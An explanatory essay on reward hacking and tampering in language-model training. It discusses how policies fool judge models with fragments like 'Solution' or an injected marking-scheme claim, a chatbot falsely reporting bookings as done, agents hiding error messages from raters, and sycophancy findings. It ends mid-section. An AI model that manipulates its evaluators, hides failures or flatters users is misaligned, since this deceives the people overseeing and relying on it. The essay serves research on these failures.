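# Manipulating human and model evaluators as tampering with the source of reward

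## Who or what supplies the reward when a language model is trained?

In reinforcement learning, a system produces outputs, receives a score for each one, and shifts toward the kind that scored well. Developers apply it to a language model after the model has learned to predict text from a very large body of writing. In chess, the rules determine the score. No rule can score most of what people ask a language model to do, such as explaining a contract or drafting an awkward letter, so a person or a model has to read the output and judge it. These evaluators make mistakes, and training for high scores can also push the system toward text that leads them to make those mistakes, such as flattery for an evaluator who likes it or a polished but incorrect proof for one who doesn't check the algebra.

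### Policy, reward and update

The *policy* is the model being trained, viewed as a rule that turns an input into an output. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and its parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) determine the probability of every possible next token. The same policy can therefore give many different answers to a question, some more likely than others. The *reward* is a single number assigned to one complete answer.

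Training is a loop. The policy draws an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$, the answer receives its reward, and an algorithm nudges the parameters $\theta$ in the direction

$$\Delta\theta \;\propto\; A \cdot \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

Here $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the policy gives answer $y$, and $A$ is the credit for that answer, which is its reward relative to a baseline. Positive credit makes the answer and similar answers more probable, and negative credit makes them less probable. The reward enters this calculation only as a number, so an answer that scores well for a bad reason gets the same update as it would if the reason were good.

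Training a language model depends heavily on the *reward source*, the whole process that produces the reward, including the *evaluator* that scores the output and the information available to that evaluator.

### Three kinds of evaluator

In the simplest case, the evaluator is a person, such as a hired contractor or a user who presses a thumbs-up button in a finished product. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI used contractors to train its InstructGPT models. The company hired about 40 of them through a screening test and had them rank between four and nine outputs for the same prompt from best to worst. Their judgments were noisy, and they agreed with one another on about 73% of comparisons. Customers had written many of the prompts, so the contractors often had to guess from the prompt alone what the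 customer wanted.

People are too slow to sit inside the training loop. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, trained a very small policy for a mere 300 steps, and each run still consumed 76,800 scored answers. Developers therefore collect a limited stock of human choices and fit a *preference model* to them (many papers call it a reward model). This is a language model altered so that it outputs one number, $R$, in place of text. The usual link between that number and the human choices is the Bradley-Terry formula, which dates from 1952:

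$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{e^{R(A)}}{e^{R(A)} + e^{R(B)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(R(A) - R(B))}}$$

Two outputs with equal scores are each chosen half the time. An output that scores 1 point higher than the other wins about 73% of comparisons, and one that scores 3 points higher wins about 95%. Fitting the model adjusts its parameters to make the choices people actually made as probable as possible. The policy then trains on $R$, and no human reads the outputs it is trained on.

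The formula assumes that every output has some hidden strength and that the observed choices are a noisy reflection of it, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains. Enough data will average out the noise, but not a taste that the raters share. If most of them prefer confident prose, then confident prose is "stronger" in the formula's sense, and a perfectly fitted preference model will reward it. InstructGPT's preference model correctly predicted about 72% of the choices made by the contractors it had learned from and about 70% of those made by contractors it had never seen, which is roughly how well contractors predict each other's choices.

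The remaining kind of evaluator is a *judge model*, a language model that developers prompt or train to grade another model's outputs. Developers can turn its judgments into a numerical reward in several ways. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, had the judge give a mark from 0 to 9 and averaged the possible marks, weighted by the probability the judge assigned to each. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, ran the judge eight times on each answer and used the fraction of favourable verdicts as the reward, so six out of eight gave 0.75. In both experiments the judge was *frozen*, meaning that its parameters stayed fixed while the policy trained against it.

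Judges also differ in what they are shown. Lyu and colleagues gave theirs a reference answer to compare against, but often the judge has only the question and the proposed answer. Zhou (2026) argues in *More Convincing, Not More Correct* that a judge without a reference answer scores how plausible the proposed answer looks, unless it is made to commit to its own answer first.

The running example from here on comes from Wang (2026), *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* Wang trained a policy with 1.5 billion parameters on grade-school word problems. The judge was a frozen model from the same family, Qwen2.5, and was nearly five times as large. Its prompt contained the problem, the proposed solution, and a yes-or-no question about whether the final answer was correct. The reward was based on how strongly the judge favored "yes", rescaled to lie between 0 and 1.

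In one problem, Randy drew 5 pictures, Peter drew 3 more than Randy, and Quincy drew 20 more than Peter, and the task was to find how many they drew altogether. At training step 57, the policy correctly calculated that Peter drew 8 and Quincy 28, explained that the total is the sum of the three numbers, and wrote out 5 + 8 + 28, but gave the result as 31 instead of 41. The answer was tidily written, and the judge scored it at 0.82, comfortably high enough to count as accepted.

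The pictures answer matters because it scored 0.82, and that score affects the training update in the same way as any other 0.82. The answer contains no flattery and no plea to the judge. By itself, it doesn't prove anything about training, since a weak solver makes slips like this anyway.

### Answer checkers and test suites

When an answer key exists, a short program can score a response by extracting the final answer and comparing it with the key. For code, a test suite runs the submitted program on set inputs and checks the outputs. A checker would have given the pictures answer zero because 31 is not 41, and better wording above the final answer would not have changed the score.

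Checkers do make mistakes. Lyu and colleagues compared theirs with a blind manual audit, and the two agreed on 195 of 200 responses. In all five disagreements, the answer was correct but the policy had not put it in the required box. Such errors are a nuisance for training, but unlike the judge's errors, they penalize formatting mistakes and can't be exploited through persuasion. Test suites are weaker in one respect, because a program can pass every test and still fail on inputs that nobody thought to include.

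Kenton and colleagues explain that judges are for tasks without correct labels, since one would simply train on the labels if they were available. Their examples include summaries of long documents, open-ended research and trade-offs between values. Such tasks were common among the customer prompts that Ouyang and colleagues sorted by type. Open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57% of these prompts, while classification and question answering, the types easiest to mark automatically, made up about 18%.

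To count a judge's mistakes, researchers need to know the right answers, so many of the cleanest experiments use mathematics, where a judge isn't strictly necessary. Trusted answers of this kind are called *gold labels*. Researchers keep them from the policy and usually from the judge too, though Lyu and colleagues let their judges see the reference answer. As long as a judge supplies the reward, researchers use the gold labels only to measure the outcome.

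### How a group of scores becomes an update

Most of these experiments turn scores into credit using group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (Shao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduced. A year and a half later, *On the optimization dynamics of RLVR* (2025) called it the workhorse for training models to reason. Its predecessor, proximal policy optimization, needed a second network, often as big as the policy, to estimate the expected reward on each prompt. GRPO instead gets this baseline by sampling several answers to the same prompt and comparing their scores.

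If the rewards in a group have mean $\bar r$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, an answer with reward $r_i$ gets the credit

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\sigma}$$

Suppose four answers score 0.9, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1. The mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation about 0.32, so the credits are roughly +1.3, +0.6, −0.6 and −1.3. The policy becomes more likely to produce the top two answers and less likely to produce the others. If all four had scored 0.9, every credit would be zero and the prompt would provide no training signal. *RePO* (2025) notes this weakness for prompts that are much too easy or much too hard.

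This arithmetic shapes the effect of an evaluator's mistakes in two ways. First, credit is relative, so even a bad answer gains credit if it scores above its group's average. Second, when the score covers the answer as a whole, every token in the answer receives the same credit. If the pictures answer beat its group's average (the margin would depend on the other seven scores), then the closing "= 31" gained exactly as much credit as the correct additions before it.

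Developers can limit how much the policy changes during training. GRPO clips each update so that a single step gains nothing from moving a token's probability far from its old value. Developers can also penalize the policy for drifting away from the model it started as, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. Ouyang and colleagues used such a penalty because they worried about the policy over-optimizing against the preference model. But Lyu and colleagues left it out, as did Wang, and Liu and colleagues omitted it by default because it hadn't improved their results.

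### Observed and intended reward

The *observed reward* is the score the policy receives. The *intended reward* is the score it would receive if the evaluator judged as its designers want. For the pictures answer, the observed reward was 0.82 and the intended reward was 0.

Over many answers, and with simple accept-or-reject verdicts, one can write the average difference down exactly. Zhou gives it as

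$$\text{acceptance rate} - \text{accuracy} = (1 - a)\,f - a\,m$$

where $a$ is the share of answers that are right, $f$ is the *false-positive rate* (the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts) and $m$ is the share of right answers that it rejects. The observed reward can therefore climb in more than one way. The policy can get more problems right, which is what everyone hoped for. Or $f$ can rise: accuracy stays where it was, and the wrong answers become more acceptable.

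The run series that produced the pictures answer looks like the latter. Over 150 training steps, the share of test answers that the judge accepted rose from 66% to 78%, while the share that were correct was 61% at both the start and the end. When Wang repeated the recipe with the gold label as the reward, the same policy's accuracy rose by about five percentage points. That control rests on two runs, and the gain could be anywhere from one point to ten, but it suggests that the policy had room to improve and that training on the judge's reward failed to produce the improvement. Raising the observed reward without raising the intended one is called *reward hacking*.

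The intended reward is not recorded anywhere as a second number, though in arithmetic the answer key comes close. Elsewhere researchers need a stand-in. Liu and colleagues, who trained policies on general instructions, used a larger language model as their "gold-standard" judge, which can itself be wrong. Sometimes the gap between the intended and actual reward is already present in the instructions given to human evaluators. Ouyang and colleagues told their contractors to put helpfulness to the user first during training, but to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation, "since this is what we really care about".

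### Two routes to the evaluator

A policy can influence its evaluator through the text it submits. It may also have *side access*, meaning access to the systems around the evaluator, such as the test files, the scoring code, or the stored past scores. Side access arises mostly when the policy works as an agent, running commands and editing files on a computer. For example, an agent asked to make a failing test pass can repair the program or delete the test. Lyu and colleagues point to a growing set of studies on loopholes in coding environments and on exploits by agents that use tools.

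Side access is, at least in principle, an ordinary security problem. Engineers can make the test files read-only, run the scorer on a separate machine and keep the score records out of reach. None of that would have helped with the pictures answer, because the policy in that run had nothing to edit and the judge saw only a few sentences of arithmetic. An evaluator has to read the output to score it, so a policy can still influence the evaluator through the submitted text, however well everything else is secured. The discussion below is about this kind of influence, including whether it counts as tampering with the reward or only as gaming it.

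## Is persuading an evaluator tampering with the reward, or only gaming it?

When a judge accepts a wrong answer, either the reward source already had a fault that let the answer through, or the policy changed the reward source. Everitt and Hutter (2019) make this distinction in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*. They write about agents, which are systems that act to collect reward. With a language model, the policy is the agent and the answer is its action. An agent *games* the reward if it exploits a mistake in the process that computes it, and *tampers* with the reward if it modifies that process. Both the original paper and a 2021 revision, which added Ramana Kumar and Victoria Krakovna as authors, are mainly about tampering.

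An agent that rewrites its own scoring code is clearly tampering with the reward, not only gaming it. Text written to persuade an evaluator is harder to classify, because reading an answer changes the evaluator, even if only briefly.

### Paths from action to reward

Everitt and Hutter's main tool is the *causal influence diagram*, a drawing of what affects what in a decision problem. A square stands for a decision by the agent, a diamond for a quantity the agent tries to maximize, and a circle for anything else that can vary. A solid arrow means that one thing causally affects another. A dotted arrow from a variable to a decision means only that the agent knows the variable's value when it decides. The arrows never form a loop, so if something changes over time, each later state gets its own circle.

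*Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a program that recommends a daily calorie intake and whose objective is the user's fitness. The best intake depends on how active the user is, but the program can't measure activity and has only a step count from a fitness tracker. In the paper's diagram, arrows run from activity to the step count and to fitness, from the step count to the recommendation, and from the recommendation to fitness.

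The program could influence a variable as a means to more reward only if a chain of arrows leads from the program's decision to that variable and then on to the reward. Without the first part of the chain, the program has no way to influence the variable, and without the second it has no reason to. Activity affects fitness, but no arrow leads from the recommendation to activity, so the program can't gain by changing how much the user walks. If the advice affects how much the user exercises next week, however, a correct diagram needs a circle for next week's activity, with an arrow in from the recommendation and an arrow out to fitness. Changing the user's habits is then a possible means to reward.

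The test can rule out an incentive to influence X but can't establish one. If the diagram is right and no path runs through X, influencing X cannot be a means to reward. If there is a path, influencing X may or may not increase the reward. For example, if an agent's reward function already gives everything the maximum reward, a path runs through that function but the agent has no reason to influence it. If every path from X to the reward passes through the agent's own later decisions, the agent's only reason to influence X is to become better informed.

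When a policy trains against a judge, its answer affects the verdict, which affects the reward. This is true of both honest and deceptive answers, so we can't tell them apart from the causal diagram without first specifying which kinds of influence are improper.

### Tampering in a gridworld

Everitt and Hutter write the observed reward at time $t$ as $R(S_t; \Theta^R_t)$, where $S_t$ is the state of the world and $\Theta^R_t$ is the reward function's parameters at that time. The intended reward is $R(S_t; \Theta^R_*)$, where $\Theta^R_*$ is the parameters the designers meant it to have. In their example, an agent pushes rocks and diamonds around a gridworld, a simple game on a board of squares. The designers want diamonds, but no rocks, in a goal area.

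In *reward function tampering*, the agent changes the parameters. Two squares on the board hold them, and the reward is

$$R_t = \theta_{\text{diamond}} \cdot (\text{diamonds in goal area}) + \theta_{\text{rock}} \cdot (\text{rocks in goal area})$$

Each parameter is either +1 or −1 and flips when the agent stands on its square. When the agent visits the user's square, the user resets the parameters to the intended values, +1 for diamonds and −1 for rocks. The parameters initially reward rocks instead of diamonds. An agent that maximizes its observed reward sets both parameters to +1 and brings every diamond and rock it can find to the goal area. With one diamond and two rocks there, its observed reward is 3 and its intended reward is −1.

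*Input tampering* leaves the reward function alone and corrupts its input. In this version of the game, the reward depends on how many diamonds appear in the agent's view of the goal area, which covers only four squares. The agent can add a fake diamond to its view by stepping on a special square. Everitt and Hutter compare the fake to a picture taped to the camera lens. The agent fills all four squares of its view with fakes, walks to the goal area and collects the maximum reward without moving a real diamond.

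*Feedback tampering* can occur when a user's feedback keeps training the reward function while the agent acts. The agent may prevent the user from giving feedback, or manipulate the user into giving feedback that raises the reward without benefiting the user. In the 2019 version of the game, feedback can come from an expert or a fool, so the agent can affect what it will later be rewarded for by choosing whom to ask.

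### Who decides what counts as improper?

Mathematically, the parameter squares in the gridworld are part of the terrain, and an agent that flips the rock parameter is playing well. Everitt and Hutter accept this, and say that one cannot identify reward function tampering from a standard description of a reinforcement learning problem. Someone also has to state the *intended conditions* under which the designers want the reward function to be set. In the gridworld, the intended conditions are that the agent neither steps on the parameter squares nor detours around the user. Visiting the user also changes the parameters, but that influence is fine because the designers want it.

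Similar reasoning applies to inputs. A robot that turns its head changes what its camera shows, which is fine because the designers accept some variation in how the camera image relates to the facts that matter for the task. A picture stuck in front of the lens falls outside that accepted range.

Because of the condition about detours, an agent that avoids the user breaks the intended conditions even though it leaves a faulty reward function unchanged. So under this scheme, an agent can tamper with its reward by preventing a change as well as by making one.

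Everitt and Hutter exclude ordinary gaming from tampering. One of their examples is an agent that learned to circle the same few targets for points in a boat-racing game, crashing into other boats, when its designers wanted it to win the race. The scoring rule was poor, but the agent didn't tamper with it. However, they also call input tampering a specific kind of gaming, because the agent exploits a weakness in a reward function that gives reward for a fake diamond. Their two categories therefore overlap, and much of what a policy can do to an evaluator falls in or near the overlap.

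### Four ways to win over an evaluator

The clearest case of gaming is a string that a frozen judge wrongly accepts. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, found several when one of their training runs collapsed. The policy's responses had shrunk to fewer than 30 tokens and consisted of openers such as "Solution" or "Thought process:" with no solution after them. The judge, a Qwen2.5 model with 72 billion parameters, kept accepting these even though it had a reference answer to compare them with. Lyu and colleagues report that judges accept even a lone opening brace. The policy in such a run has found an input that the judge overrates, but it leaves the judge's parameters and instructions unchanged and hides nothing about its work, since the judge receives the whole response.

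Showing the evaluator a misleading view of the work is different. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a chatbot on the approval of simulated users, some of whom wanted it to book a flight or a restaurant table. The booking tool returned an error that the users couldn't see, and the chatbot learned to tell them that the booking had gone through. This is input tampering by Everitt and Hutter's definition. The users' standard was sound, since they would have rewarded a real booking, but the chatbot made its message unreliable evidence of one, much as a fake diamond makes appearance unreliable evidence of a real diamond.

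The pictures answer from Wang's run also contained a false report, since it gave the sum of 5, 8 and 28 as 31, but the judge could have caught that error. A useful test is whether a perfect reader, shown exactly what the evaluator was shown, would have given the right score. Such a reader would have noticed the wrong sum, so the fault lay with the judge. The same reader would still have scored the booking wrongly, because even a careful reading of "your table is confirmed" doesn't reveal that the tool failed.

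Whether flattery counts as gaming or tampering depends on how the rater's score is used. Suppose a rater gives an extra point to any answer that agrees with her. If her score is itself the reward, the policy is gaming it by exploiting a preference she already had. If her scores are used to train a preference model, the flattery has produced a wrong training example, and the trained model may then overrate other answers that she never saw. This second case fits Everitt and Hutter's description of feedback tampering. *Alignment Tampering* uses "tampering" similarly, for a language model that influences the preference data used to align it.

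Williams and colleagues reject the label "tampering" for their own chatbots' behavior, although they note that Everitt and Hutter's wording would cover it. They concede that the chatbot could be described mathematically as modifying the user's reward function, but they think it more natural to say that it exploits a flaw in how the user gives rewards. They call this *feedback gaming* and keep "tampering" for deeper, longer-lasting manipulation, such as changing the user's preferences or values.

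Shifting a user's standards over months is tampering even on this narrower usage, because it changes the standard that produces the reward. A user who has come to expect praise will rate a frank answer lower. But Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, argue that changing the user is not tampering with the reward. They study systems that choose articles for people and earn reward from clicks. The reward function in such a system is the fixed rule that turns clicks into numbers, and the user is part of the environment. A recommender that changes someone's opinions changes how the environment responds to its next recommendation, so they call this "transition tampering".

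Their argument also turns on whether a correct setting exists. In the gridworld, +1 for diamonds is correct whatever the agent does. A reader's political opinions have no such fixed value, and they can change for good reasons as the person reads. In a simulation with 30 recommendations per user, the trained recommender first tried out centrist and left-wing articles on left-leaning users, then showed them mostly right-wing articles that they seldom clicked. This hardened their views and made them more likely to click on left-wing articles later. (Kasirzadeh and Evans built the hardening effect into the simulated users, so the result shows that a recommender can learn to exploit such an effect, and doesn't measure how strong the effect is in real people.)

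The disagreement is mostly about what the reward source includes. If a platform's reward is a count of clicks, it is natural to leave the user out. But when a rater's judgment is the reward, or is what a preference model is supposed to imitate, the rater is part of the source, so changing her standards is reward tampering.

### Can a policy tamper with a frozen judge?

The argument for calling persuasion only gaming is that a frozen judge is a fixed function $r = J_\phi(x, y)$ of the problem $x$ and the answer $y$, with parameters $\phi$. The judge would have given an answer the same score at step 0 as at step 57, so the error existed before the policy found it. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), an early proposal for training agents on learned reward functions, takes this view and lists a reward model's vulnerability to adversarial inputs (inputs that provoke a mistake)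 as a source of gaming. The judge's internal activity also differs with every answer it reads, including the honest ones. If that were enough for tampering, a correct solution would be tampering with the judge by convincing it.

The case for "yes" looks at the verdict while it forms. A judge model receives its grading instructions as text and the answer as more text. An answer can therefore affect which standard the judge applies, besides being the thing the judge applies it to. Write the score as

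$$r = R(y;\, c(y))$$

where $c(y)$ is the standard in force once the judge has read the answer, and let $c_*$ be the standard the designers wrote into the prompt. If $c(y) = c_*$ and the score is still too high, the judge has made an ordinary mistake. If the answer has moved $c(y)$ away from $c_*$, the path runs from the action to a reward parameter to the reward, as it does when the agent steps on the rock square. The change may last for only one reading, but Everitt and Hutter's definitions don't require a lasting change. They require an influence outside the intended conditions, and people who write grading instructions presumably don't intend the answers to rewrite them.

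The two positions agree on the pictures answer. The judge had to decide whether the final answer was correct, and nothing in the solution encouraged it to assess anything else. It applied the right standard but missed a wrong sum. The tidy layout may have made the judge less careful, but plenty of correct solutions are tidy too. If that counts as corrupting the judge, nearly every well-presented answer does it, and the word "tampering" is no longer useful.

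Suppose the same answer had ended with an extra sentence claiming that, under a revised marking scheme, any solution with full working counts as correct, and the judge had accepted the claim. (The answer Wang's judge scored contained nothing like this.) On the first position this is still gaming, because $\phi$ hasn't changed and the same trick would have worked on the first day of training. On the second it is tampering, because the judge is now marking to a different standard. The two sides agree on the facts here but differ over whether to draw the standard the judge applies as a separate circle from the judge.

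A response containing only the word "Solution" is harder to classify. Zhao and colleagues found that removing the question from the judge's prompt made the judge much less vulnerable to such strings. Perhaps a judge that sees a question followed by "Solution" starts solving the problem instead of grading the answer, which the second position could count as a change of standard. More ordinary explanations would also fit. The term $c(y)$ is hard to interpret because the score alone doesn't show whether the judge misapplied the right standard or correctly applied the wrong one.

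The second position is stronger for human raters because a person, unlike a model with frozen parameters, can be changed by the outputs they rate. If a policy's compliment on Monday makes a rater more lenient on Tuesday, the policy has changed the source of the reward, and correcting Monday's score won't correct Tuesday's.

### What the label decides

Whether a behavior counts as tampering or gaming does not determine how harmful it is. The AI company Anthropic describes the forms of gaming in one of its experiments as relatively harmless. It found that models trained on them could go on to tamper with their reward function, while a model trained only to be helpful never tried to in 100,000 trials. But the chatbots that Williams and colleagues class as gaming their users' feedback learned to encourage drug use and violence in users who rewarded it.

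The label does affect the choice of remedy. According to *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, gaming can in principle be solved by improving the reward model, whereas tampering bypasses or changes the reward model. The frozen-judge case fits this description of gaming well. Zhao and colleagues had a language model write solutions to 20,000 problems, kept only the opening sentence of each, marked these fragments as wrong, and added them to 160,000 ordinary grading examples. On a mixed set of questions, the 72-billion-parameter judge had accepted "Thought process:" 67% of the time. A judge one-tenth that size, retrained on the combined data, never accepted it, although the phrase itself was not among the added examples. On another set of questions, however, a larger retrained judge still accepted a lone comma about 5% of the time.

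Everitt and Hutter's remedies change the agent's incentives instead. One of them, *current reward function optimization*, has the agent evaluate every future it considers with the reward function it has now. At time $k$, the agent maximizes $\sum_t R(S_t; \Theta^R_k)$ rather than $\sum_t R(S_t; \Theta^R_t)$, so it gains nothing directly by changing the parameters that will apply later. Its behavior still depends on what it assumes about its own later actions. If it takes into account that new parameters would change those actions, it avoids the user to protect its faulty parameters, and gathers rocks. If it plans as though its later actions would still serve its present parameters, it has no reason to avoid the user, and it gathers diamonds once the user has corrected it.

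This remedy would not have changed the outcome of Wang's run. The judge was frozen, so the present and future reward functions were already identical, and the pictures answer would still have scored 0.82. This is the best practical reason to classify exploiting a frozen judge as gaming, even for someone convinced by the argument about $c(y)$. An agent with no incentive to change its reward function can still have a strong incentive to find the function's mistakes.

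The remedy for input tampering is to give the evaluator better evidence. Everitt and Hutter suggest giving the reward function the full history of the agent's actions and observations, which in the booking task would mean showing users the tool's error message. They also propose basing the reward on the agent's own beliefs about the world, provided the reward function can interpret those beliefs correctly. The 2019 version says that this helps only with input tampering, not with other kinds of gaming. Wang's judge already had the entire solution, so more evidence of this kind would not have helped.

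When a rater's choices train a preference model, two remedies apply. One is to use a learning process whose outcome the policy cannot influence. The other is decoupled feedback, in which people judge an action other than the one the policy carried out. Both are meant to stop the policy from benefiting by corrupting its feedback.

These ideas are much harder to apply to users whose opinions shift. Kasirzadeh and Evans point out that three of Everitt and Hutter's remedies assume that the hidden variable being protected, here the user's real opinions, doesn't affect the next state. But a recommender's state records what the user clicked, and those opinions drive the clicks. Without that link, the system couldn't learn what anyone likes. The remaining option is to score recommendations against a fixed model of the user's tastes. That removes the reward for changing the user, but someone who develops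 an interest in politics on their own would keep getting recommendations based on their old tastes.

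## Does training on human approval teach models to flatter and mislead people?

People who rate a model's output usually have a few minutes for each item and often see only part of what the model did. They approve output that looks right, and training then favors it. Such output is usually right, so training on approval mostly works. But if mistakes that raters miss are easier to produce than correct answers, training will favor the mistakes.

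In an early example from 2017, researchers used human feedback to train a simulated robot hand to grasp a ball. The raters watched from a single camera angle. The hand learned to move between the camera and the ball, which looked like a grasp, and the raters approved.

### Raters who see only part of what happened

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyzes what training does when the policy sees everything and the rater doesn't. In its main example, an agent has to install graphics drivers on a user's computer, and then CUDA, a package that lets programs run calculations on the graphics card. The rater sees only a log of messages. If the CUDA installation fails, an error appears in the log, unless the agent has added a few characters to its command to discard error messages. With the error hidden, the log looks exactly like that of an agent that installed the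 drivers and stopped without trying to install CUDA.

Here is what each outcome is worth to the user, and what the rater would guess from the log:

| What happened | True value | Value judged from the log |
|---|---|---|
| Drivers and CUDA installed | 11 | 11 |
| CUDA failed, error shown | −4 | −4 |
| CUDA failed, error hidden | −5 | −2 |
| Drivers installed, CUDA not attempted | 1 | −2 |

The hidden failure is worth one point less than the visible one because the user dislikes having errors hidden. The two −2s are averages, because when the log doesn't mention CUDA, the rater thinks the agent is equally likely to have stopped early (worth 1) or hidden a failure (worth −5).

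Suppose the CUDA installation works half the time. An agent that shows its errors is worth (11 − 4)/2 = 3.5 on average, and the rater judges it correctly. An agent that hides them is worth only (11 − 5)/2 = 3, but the rater values it at (11 − 2)/2 = 4.5. Training on her choices therefore selects the agent that hides its errors, even though she already suspects half of the silent logs. With these values, she would have to suspect more than five in six of them before training favored the agent that shows its errors.

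Lang and colleagues call this *deceptive inflation*. To define it, they track how far the rater overrates a policy on average, $\bar{E}^+$, and how far she underrates it, $\bar{E}^-$. If $J$ is the policy's true average value and $J_{\text{obs}}$ is its average value as judged by the rater, then

$$J_{\text{obs}} - J = \bar{E}^+ - \bar{E}^-$$

A policy shows deceptive inflation relative to a reference policy if it raises both $\bar{E}^+$ and $J_{\text{obs}}$. Hiding errors raises $\bar{E}^+$ from 0 to 1.5 and $J_{\text{obs}}$ from 3.5 to 4.5. The definition depends only on what the rater comes to believe, so the agent needn't intend to deceive.

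*Overjustification* is the opposite failure, in which a policy lowers $\bar{E}^-$ at the cost of a lower $J$ by wasting effort on proving that it has done well. Suppose now that CUDA installs successfully only one time in ten, and that the rater suspects a hidden failure behind 90% of silent logs. The best policy is to install the drivers and stop, which is worth 1, but the rater would value that silent log at −4.4. Attempting the CUDA installation with errors showing is worth −2.5, and the rater values it correctly, so training selects it. The agent makes an attempt that will probably fail, only because the log will then show that it hid no failure. Lang and colleagues compare this to a PhD student who spends an entire weekly meeting on last week's work and leaves no time to plan the next steps.

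They also prove that at least one of these two failures must occur when a policy that looks best but isn't replaces one that is truly best but doesn't look best. The proof assumes that what happened fully determines what the rater sees. Switching to the policy that looks best raises $J_{\text{obs}}$ and lowers $J$, so the left side of the equation goes up. The right side must go up too, so $\bar{E}^+$ rises (deceptive inflation), $\bar{E}^-$ falls (overjustification), or both.

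One possible correction is to tell the learning algorithm what the rater can see and what she infers from it. Lang and colleagues tried this in four small simulations where ordinary training had chosen the wrong policy. It found the right policy in three, though they attribute one of those successes to luck. It failed in the first CUDA example above, where a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent was suppressing errors, so the algorithm can't learn from the ratings how the user values each case separately. The method also needs an accurate model of the rater's beliefs, which differ from person to person.

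### Do raters reward agreement?

The rater in these examples would judge correctly if she could see everything. Real raters may also enjoy hearing that they are right, and they would still enjoy it if they saw the whole record. A policy trained on their approval would then learn *sycophancy*, which means telling people what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy.

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta for sycophancy. The assistants commented more favorably on a poem, an argument or a mathematical solution if the user claimed to like it or to have written it. When users answered a correct reply with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", the assistants sometimes switched to a wrong one. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions. When a user tentatively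 suggested a wrong answer, accuracy dropped by as much as 27%, and Llama 2 was affected most. The assistants also went along with users who credited famous poems to the wrong poet, even though the assistants could name the right one when asked.

To see whether human choices encouraged this, Sharma and colleagues took 15,000 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF, a public Anthropic dataset in which crowdworkers picked the answer they preferred. GPT-4 compared the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy, and the researchers fitted a statistical model to predict the crowdworkers' choices from those features. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, though not always the top one. The crowdworkers also favored truthful answers. No single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about six percentage points.

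Training can magnify even a six-point advantage. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a 56% chance of winning corresponds to a score advantage of about 0.24. Suppose GRPO compares four equally good answers, two of which agree with the user and so score 0.24 higher than the others. The standard deviation of the four scores is 0.12, so the agreeable answers each get a credit of +1 and the others −1. A gap ten times as large would produce the same credits, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation. In practice the answers also differ in other ways, which dilutes the effect, but agreement consistently raises the score.

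Sharma and colleagues optimized answers against the preference model that Anthropic had built to train Claude 2. Some forms of sycophancy increased and others decreased, perhaps because the preference model rewarded many things besides agreement. But the answers selected with it were less truthful than those selected with the same model when the prompt had the user explicitly ask for the truth.

Agreement is also often deserved. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) took this into account in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, a Meta study of three datasets of human choices. For each dataset, they calculated how often the preferred answer was more validating than its rival, minus how often it was less validating. The margin was 10.6 points in HH-RLHF, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors vote between two models' answers, and only 1.5 in Community Alignment, which samples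 annotators from five countries. In all three, the two answers were most often equally validating.

Much of this preference for validation appeared where the user was right. The datasets disagreed on the more worrying cases, where the user was wrong. When users made invalid moral or interpersonal claims, Chatbot Arena voters favored the more validating answer by 23.4 points and HH-RLHF crowdworkers by 3.4, while Community Alignment annotators leaned against it by 2.3. Raters therefore prefer undeserved agreement in some datasets, depending on who they are and what they are asked to judge. Bhattacharjee and colleagues add that a model rewarded even for deserved agreement could learn that agreement earns reward without learning when it is deserved.

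In three open models, with 3, 7 and 8 billion parameters, most sycophancy appeared before developers trained on preferences, which suggests that human approval was not its main cause. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, compared copies of the models that developers had released after each stage of training. On three tests of sycophancy, copies made after supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers, already scored at least 92% as high as copies made after the later preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. In one model, OLMo 3, agreement with users' opinions rose by 2.2 points during preference training, then by 11.7 points during a later stage of reinforcement learning on automatically checkable rewards.

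This is good evidence against blaming preference training for most of the sycophancy in these models, but it leaves some room for approval as a cause:

- Larger models wrote many of the fine-tuning examples, and those models had been through preference training of their own. Some of the flattery could have come from there.
- All three developers used methods that learn from a fixed stock of answer pairs. The policy never had the chance to search for new answers that would please a preference model.
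- In all three models' preference data, the chosen answers were more strongly associated than the rejected ones with an internal pattern of activity that Yang and colleagues had linked to sycophancy. The pairs did pull toward it, if weakly.

Sycophancy now varies widely between models. *Measuring and Detecting Harmful AI Sycophancy* (2026) reports rates for 17 models, which average 40% for the Mistral family, 35% for Qwen and 30% for Gemma, but 12% for GPT and 11% for Gemini. None of the eight closed models exceeded 17.5%. Among the 12 models with a score on LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena), where scores come from people's votes, those with higher scores tended to be less sycophantic. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that pursuing approval always produces flattery, though the developers of the most popular models may have worked harder to remove it.

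### Raters with a time limit

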